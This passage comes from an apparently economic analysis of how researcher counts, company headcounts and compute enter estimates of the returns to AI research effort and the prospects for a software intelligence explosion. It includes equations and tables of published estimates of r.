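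ln(*P*₂/*P*₁) = ln(*A*₂/*A*₁) + ln(*Q*₂/*Q*₁)

Growth in the number of authors accounted for 98.9 percent of the growth in papers from 2022 to 2025, or 91.1 percent when first authors get all the credit. The figures imply that the number of active authors rose from about 155,600 in 2021 to 308,600 in 2025, or 19 percent a year.

That does not mean the number of researchers doubled, because about three-quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. More than half of the authors active in 2021 also posted no computer science paper on arXiv in 2025, though some were surely still doing research.

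People who published in both 2021 and 2025 raised their output by 41 percent, from 0.70 to 0.99 papers a year, but the overall average stayed stable because newcomers averaged only 0.33. AI may have helped the established authors, but a doctoral student in 2021 could be running a laboratory by 2025 and would probably publish more anyway. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found fairly flat output among people in all fields who had posted on arXiv before 2020, after dividing credit for each paper among its coauthors. The results may differ because Brand covered all fields, and computer science has grown unusually fast.

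AI could also inflate the number of authors. If it lets people who couldn't have finished a paper before do so, the calculation counts them as new authors, and output per author may not rise. Li and colleagues' method can't distinguish them from people who have taken up research as a job.

New submission rules could also affect the counts. According to Li and colleagues, since January 2026 arXiv has automatically approved only people who have an institutional email address and have already written an arXiv paper in the same area. Anyone else needs a personal endorsement. About two-thirds of the authors active in 2025 first posted after 2021, so if growth in the number of authors slows, it will be harder to tell whether the field has slowed or the rule has kept new authors out. In 2027, the machine learning conference ICLR will limit each author to one submission that has no eligible reviewer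 among its authors, which gives teams a reason to add a coauthor who can review.

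## How the counts enter models of AI software progress

Economists who study AI progress want to know how much research it takes to improve AI software, and they often measure research by the number of people doing it. The answer bears on whether AI systems that do AI research could cause a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software running on the same hardware.

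### The equation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

*A* is software efficiency, or how much AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power (compute). If a new method reaches the same result with half the compute, *A* has doubled. dA/dt is how fast *A* improves, and *E* is research input, which for now means the number of researchers.

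The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work, doubling their number makes progress only about 41 percent faster. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, the same number of researchers produces slower percentage growth as the software gets better.

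Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, *g*_A = A^(−β) · E^λ. If efficiency grows steadily, *g*_A does not change, so growth in the number of researchers must exactly make up for ideas getting harder to find. In logarithms, λ*g*_E = β*g*_A, where *g*_E is the growth rate of research input. Rearranging this gives the returns to research effort, *r*:

r = λ/β = *g*_A / *g*_E

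This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Researchers can calculate it from two growth rates without measuring λ and β separately.

If AI systems do all the research, doubling their efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers. *E* then rises in proportion to *A*, and *g*_A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up as the software improves if *r* is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, but each doubling takes longer than the last if *r* is below 1.

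The speed of an explosion depends on the values of λ and β, not just on *r*. Chan and colleagues use average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which make each doubling take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. Halving both exponents would leave *r* unchanged but lengthen this to about 32 months. A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses nearly the same equation but caps λ at 1.

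### What a wrong count does to r

A count that always includes one researcher in ten gives the right *r*, because the constant fraction cancels, but a definition that widens over time lowers the estimate of *r*. Tadepalli's central figures, growth of 0.92 log points a year in efficiency and 0.86 in research input, give an *r* of 1.07. If the count included 50 percent of researchers at first and 60 percent three years later, the measured growth of research input would rise by 0.06 log points a year and *r* would fall to 1.00. Element AI widened its definition in 2020.

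If companies are publishing less of their work, counts of authors may understate the growth in research input, which would make the estimate of *r* too high.

### Which people the models count

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from publication records in three fields of AI. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill measured labor as the number of unique authors who had published in each field. Ho and Whitfill also tried using the headcount of OpenAI, which has grown by 0.85 log points a year, or a factor of about 2.3, since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

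Tadepalli averages that figure with one from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) to get the baseline of 0.86. Their paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, puts the growth in AI companies' headcount at about 140 percent a year, or 0.88 log points.

Tadepalli's range runs from 0.64 to 1.15. The upper end comes from treating the compute used for experiments as part of research input. Tadepalli set the lower end below the baseline by the same ratio as the upper end is above it, without basing it on any count.

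Company headcounts include people who do no research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that total staff at frontier companies, those building the most advanced AI, has grown two- to threefold a year, but they warn that the number of researchers may not have grown at the same rate. In an invented example, a company grows from 1,000 to 2,360 employees in a year while its research staff grows from 500 to 900. Headcount rises by 0.86 log points and research staff by 0.59, so using research staff instead of headcount would raise *r* from 1.07 to 1.56.

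Davidson and colleagues also have a figure for software researchers alone, 110 percent a year, which would give an *r* of 1.24. According to Tadepalli, however, they inferred it from their model's settings rather than measuring it.

### Published estimates of r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares efficiency growth in several areas of AI and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated *r* for computer vision, and Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated it for computer chess. Tadepalli collected most of the results below.

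| Source | Area | Central estimate of *r* | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |
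| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Forethought | Several areas | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the intervals include 1. The only interval entirely above 1 is Ho and Whitfill's for language models, the area closest to the systems that would do the research. That estimate depends on publication records, which miss much of the work inside companies.

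The estimates measure different kinds of efficiency. The estimates by Ho and Whitfill concern the compute needed to train a model. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the compute needed to run one, because this determines how many automated researchers a company could operate.

### How much the choice of count matters

If efficiency grows at 0.92 log points a year, *r* falls below 1 when research input grows faster than that, or about 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli's baseline is just under 2.4-fold. A company that starts the year with 1,000 people would end it with about 2,360 at the baseline rate and about 2,510 at the threshold. The two- to threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite would put *r* between 1.33 (twofold) and 0.84 (threefold).

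| Measure of research input | Growth, log points per year | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff and experiment compute (top of Tadepalli's range) | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Company staff (Tadepalli's baseline) | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Bottom of Tadepalli's range | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| NeurIPS papers, 2022–2025 | 0.26 | 3.5 |
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |

The NeurIPS row is only an illustration, because it compares progress in the efficiency of AI models with papers on every subject the conference covers, including many unrelated to efficiency. The figure in the last row, about 23 percent a year, is one that Tadepalli mentions but does not use, and it covers a much wider group than the staff of the frontier companies.

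To find out which inputs matter most, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges for six inputs, and 49 percent of them led to an explosion. Learning the true growth of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 11 percent for the true growth of research input.

Those percentages depend on how wide a range Tadepalli gave each input. The top of the efficiency range is almost five times the bottom, but the top of the research input range is only 1.8 times the bottom. The research input range leaves out the possibility that the relevant researchers are a much larger and slower-growing group. If research input grew by 0.21 log points a year, *r* would be about 2 even at the bottom of the efficiency range, 0.42. If the range had included growth that slow, research input would probably have accounted for more than 11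 percent of the uncertainty.

Efficiency growth is still very uncertain. The four estimates behind Tadepalli's figure of 0.92 range from 0.09 to 1.17. The lowest estimate includes only improvements that help small and large models equally, and would give an *r* of about 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of tenfold growth a year for the whole process of building a model, which would give an *r* of 2.7.

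The two growth rates also cover different periods. The staff figures begin in late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025 and the other three reach back to 2012. The ratio of the two rates equals *r* only when efficiency grows steadily. If companies began hiring faster after ChatGPT and efficiency growth is still speeding up in response, the ratio understates *r*.

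### Researchers outside the frontier companies

Many improvements to AI software draw on work done elsewhere. The transformer, the design behind most language models, uses residual connections, a technique from computer vision. A count limited to one field or a few companies leaves out the people who did such work.

Chan and colleagues point out that this distorts *r* only if the number of people left out grows at a different rate from the number counted, which it probably does. If staff at frontier companies supplied half of the relevant research and a group growing by 0.21 log points a year supplied the rest, research input would grow by about 0.54 log points a year and *r* would be 1.7. But counting everyone in AI would also be a mistake, since many researchers work on problems that have no effect on the efficiency of language models. Nobody has good data on how much each group contributes.

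### Unequal researchers

A headcount gives a new graduate and a leading scientist equal weight. The standard model therefore implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, who gives this example, finds that implausible.

Differences in researchers' ability don't affect measurements of past growth if the mix of strong and weak researchers stays the same, because average ability is then a constant factor and cancels out. But the mix might change at a company that more than doubles its staff every year. If the new people are less productive on average, research input grows more slowly than headcount, and *r* is higher than an estimate based on headcount.

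Differences in ability matter more for predicting what automated researchers would do. Chan and colleagues assume that a more capable AI system is worth proportionally more researchers, but acknowledge that this is questionable. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace an exceptional one, gains in capability could be worth more than their equation allows. Tadepalli avoids part of the problem by dividing research into tasks, some of which only people can do at first. In this model, an explosion also requires AI to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. That condition looks easier to meet, since the measure corresponding to *r* is 3.45 at baseline.

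### Compute as a research input

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so the number of people is only part of research input. Cunningham and colleagues propose averaging the growth rates of three inputs, weighted by the share of spending on each: human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research. No data are available on the last of these. Using figures from Ho and Whitfill for the first two, Tadepalli calculates:

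0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

Here 0.67 is compute's share of research spending and 1.3 is the annual growth of compute spending in log points. This is the top of Tadepalli's range, where *r* is 0.80. Tadepalli keeps the staff figure as the baseline because the model does not include experiment compute.

Fixed hardware would make an explosion even harder. Suppose research input depends on labor and compute in the same proportions, one-third and two-thirds, and that each can partly substitute for the other. Doubling the number of automated researchers without adding compute would then raise research input by only 26 percent. Progress would accelerate only if *r* exceeded 3, and none of the central estimates in the table is that high.

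Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes limited compute as one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. Forethought argued in an earlier report that better algorithms also reduce the compute experiments need. Chan and colleagues explain that this may not be enough if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, because better algorithms would make both more efficient and the compute shortage would remain.

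Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labor can replace compute. The two looked like good substitutes when they counted all research compute, but labor could hardly replace compute when they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models. In practice, companies would also keep buying hardware. Davidson and colleagues model an economy in which higher output pays for more research, and in one simulation growth becomes explosive within six years.

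### AI systems that do research

Headcounts also leave out the research that AI systems now do. Tadepalli replies that AI supplied only a small share of research input in the years the estimates cover, so staff grew about as fast as total input. This is reasonable for 2023 and 2024 but much less so for 2026. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

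Suppose that change had taken a full year, that human research input grew by 0.86 log points that year, and that AI work counts the same as human work. Total research input would then have grown by about 1.15 log points. An estimate based on headcount would give an *r* of 1.07, when the correct figure was 0.80. If AI's help also made efficiency grow faster, both figures would be higher, but the one based on headcount would still be too high.

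Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect of AI's contribution more directly, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 percent since coding agents appeared, though they think the figure has been rising.

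### When the number of researchers matters

A constant error cancels out of *r*, but it does not cancel when the question is how much larger an automated workforce would be than the human one. Chan and colleagues compare the thousands of researchers at frontier companies with the number of automated researchers that one company could run. They estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, a token being a word or part of a word. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day:

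10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

That is 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the number of tokens per working day could be up to ten times higher or lower.

The calculation assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost about as much to run as today's systems. If they cost ten times as much, the estimate would be a tenth as large. The calculation also counts all of the company's compute for running models, much of which now serves customers.

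Even 2 million automated researchers would be an enormous increase over a few thousand people, but they would be only about four times CSET's estimate of 519,000 AI development workers in the United States. And 20 million would still be fewer than the 28 million Americans whom CSET's older definition includes. The narrow count of a few thousand is better here, because most of those 28 million people do nothing to improve AI models.

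Progress would speed up by a smaller factor than the workforce grows. If frontier companies employed 5,000 researchers and λ were 0.5 (both invented figures), adding enough automated researchers to reach 2 million would multiply research input by 400 but the speed of progress by only 20. Even 20 could be too high. According to Chan and colleagues, economists have tested such equations mainly where growth was a few percent a year, and some research problems have to be solved one after another regardless of how many researchers there are.
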